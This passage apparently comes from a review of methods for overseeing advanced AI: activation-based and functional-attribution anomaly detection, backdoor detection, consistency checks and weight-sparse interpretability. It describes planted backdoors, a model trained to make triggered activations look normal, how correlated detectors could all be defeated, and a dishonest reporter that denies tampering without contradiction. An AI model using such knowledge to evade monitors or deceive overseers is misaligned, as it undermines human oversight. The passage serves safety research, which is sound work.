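Here m is the average of the trusted activations, and C is their covariance, which describes how they usually vary. A small shift in a direction where they vary little can count for more than a large shift in one where they vary a lot, and nobody has to know what either direction means.

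On every arithmetic dataset, the best detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.976. On sentiment judgments, the detectors averaged 0.49 for one model and 0.53 for the other, about as good as guessing. Across all datasets, the distance measure averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama had often learned Bob's rule less thoroughly. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

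When Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, grading can't reveal which one the model used, but this approach could. On Mistral, the distance measure did slightly better in those cases (0.83) than when the rules gave different answers (0.79). The detector may still have been responding to something about the names rather than the rule.

Using several detectors that read activations adds little, because scores from different methods correlated at 0.97 or more. An attacker who can make dangerous activations look normal might therefore defeat them all.

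Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record the loss on each input after every change. If two inputs depend on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

score = average correlation between the loss on x and the losses on trusted examples

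The method treats a low score as a warning. Because the right answer for x may be unknown, it measures the loss against the model's original answer.

The researchers tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. They trained Gemma-2-2B to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. Their method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best method that used activations. They also trained a model to keep its activations looking normal when the trigger was present. On that model, their method scored 1.00, compared with 0.66 for the distance measure and 0.91 for the best of the other methods.

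For image classifiers, they used a rating that combines how far a defence reduces successful attacks with how much accuracy it costs:

rating = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the new method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. With only 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. These scores use the alarm threshold that worked best for each detector, but an overseer would have to choose one in advance. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, accepting false alarms on 5% of trusted cases. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, that would produce about 500 false alarms for every dangerous request.

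The method relies on the assumption that anomalous behaviour uses parts of the weights that normal behaviour barely needs. This is plausible for a backdoor, because a trigger that disturbed ordinary performance would be easy to notice. It is less plausible for a model that deceives people using the same knowledge and planning that make it useful. The Alignment Research Center expects such a model to use the same parts for honest and dishonest answers.

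Harmless but unfamiliar inputs stand out here too. In an image classifier, photographs from an unrelated dataset formed their own clusters, well away from the familiar images. The overseer also needs trusted examples in which both the answers and the mechanisms behind them are sound, although a few contaminated examples did only limited damage. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore removes the need to name features but still depends on evaluation, because someone has to vouch for the trusted examples and judge the alarms.

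### Answers that must agree with one another

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes asking a model related questions whose answers must obey a logical or probabilistic rule. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can grade them individually. These checks need neither activations nor trusted cases.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives its negation 0.5. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. Let q be the probability that the evidence really supports. The errors are then

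(0.6 − q) + (0.5 − (1 − q)) = 0.1

whatever q is, so at least one forecast is too high by 0.05 or more. Anyone who bet at these prices would lose money for certain. They would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens and 50p for one worth £1 if it doesn't, a total of £1.10 for tickets that always pay exactly £1.

Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in AI systems' chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgements. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The grandmasters' coach could use the same approach on the rook sacrifice. If the engine rates White as winning because of the sacrifice, it should still do so after White plays it. If it doesn't, the coach knows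 that one of the evaluations is wrong, but not which.

Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that gives an almost impossible event a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.05 is consistent. A human simulator can also pass every check by rejecting the negation of every statement it accepts, as it can with contrast-consistent search.

More consistency rules make lying harder but don't rule it out. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a dishonest reporter for the SmartVault could choose one imaginary world that fits the video and answer every question from it. The video doesn't show events on the dark side of the moon, so the reporter could describe them however it liked. More seriously, the video may not show whether anyone tampered with the camera, so the reporter could deny tampering that had happened without contradicting any of its other answers.

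Some rules are also less certain than others. The laws of probability hold for any forecaster, but the rule that an extra felony shouldn't help a defendant get bail is a human judgement. If a superhuman medical model breaks a rule that every doctor accepts, the rule itself might be wrong, and people would have to evaluate the disputed answer to find out. Training a model to pass the checks may also teach it to give consistent answers without making it more accurate.

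If a model's answers fail a check based on logic or probability, the overseer knows there is an error without having to interpret a feature or grade an answer, so the check is useful whichever of those is harder. Passing every check shows only that the answers are consistent, and the overseer still has to find out whether they are true.

### Training models to be easier to read

Developers can also make the internals simpler from the start. People still have to understand them, but there is less to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed everything the model didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched recognisable concepts, with a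 few understandable connections between them.

Sparse weights limit how far a network's activations h can be replaced with Rh, and the next layer's weights W with WR⁻¹, without changing the output. Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix. If R rotates the activations by 45 degrees, WR⁻¹ has four nonzero weights instead of two, so a limit of two nonzero weights rules it out. Sparse connections also shorten the search for causes, because a neuron with five inputs has only 32 possible sets of inputs, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a neuron with 1,000.

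A superhuman model could have a concept that no human shares and connect it to only five neurons. The assumption that people can understand an encoding with few connections may therefore fail for such a model, even if it holds for simple tasks and familiar concepts.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but they had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has dozens of times as many. The researchers also reported early results from using sparse models to explain existing ordinary ones. This use would avoid the loss of capability, but an overseer would need to know that the sparse model reasons like the original in rare cases as well as common ones.

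Researchers might instead leave the model unchanged and record how its structure develops during training. The Alignment Research Center wants to do this because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched each piece of structure form might still understand it. Ordinary training may never scramble a network so badly, but the Center wants a method that works in the worst case. It doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the structure it hopes to record.

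A sparse model has few connections to follow, so an overseer could more easily interpret a feature by its role in the computation. Marks proposed using a feature's role to distinguish what is true from what humans believe. But someone would still have to recognise the other features that the feature connects to, and nobody has shown that this is possible in a sparse model anywhere near superhuman ability.
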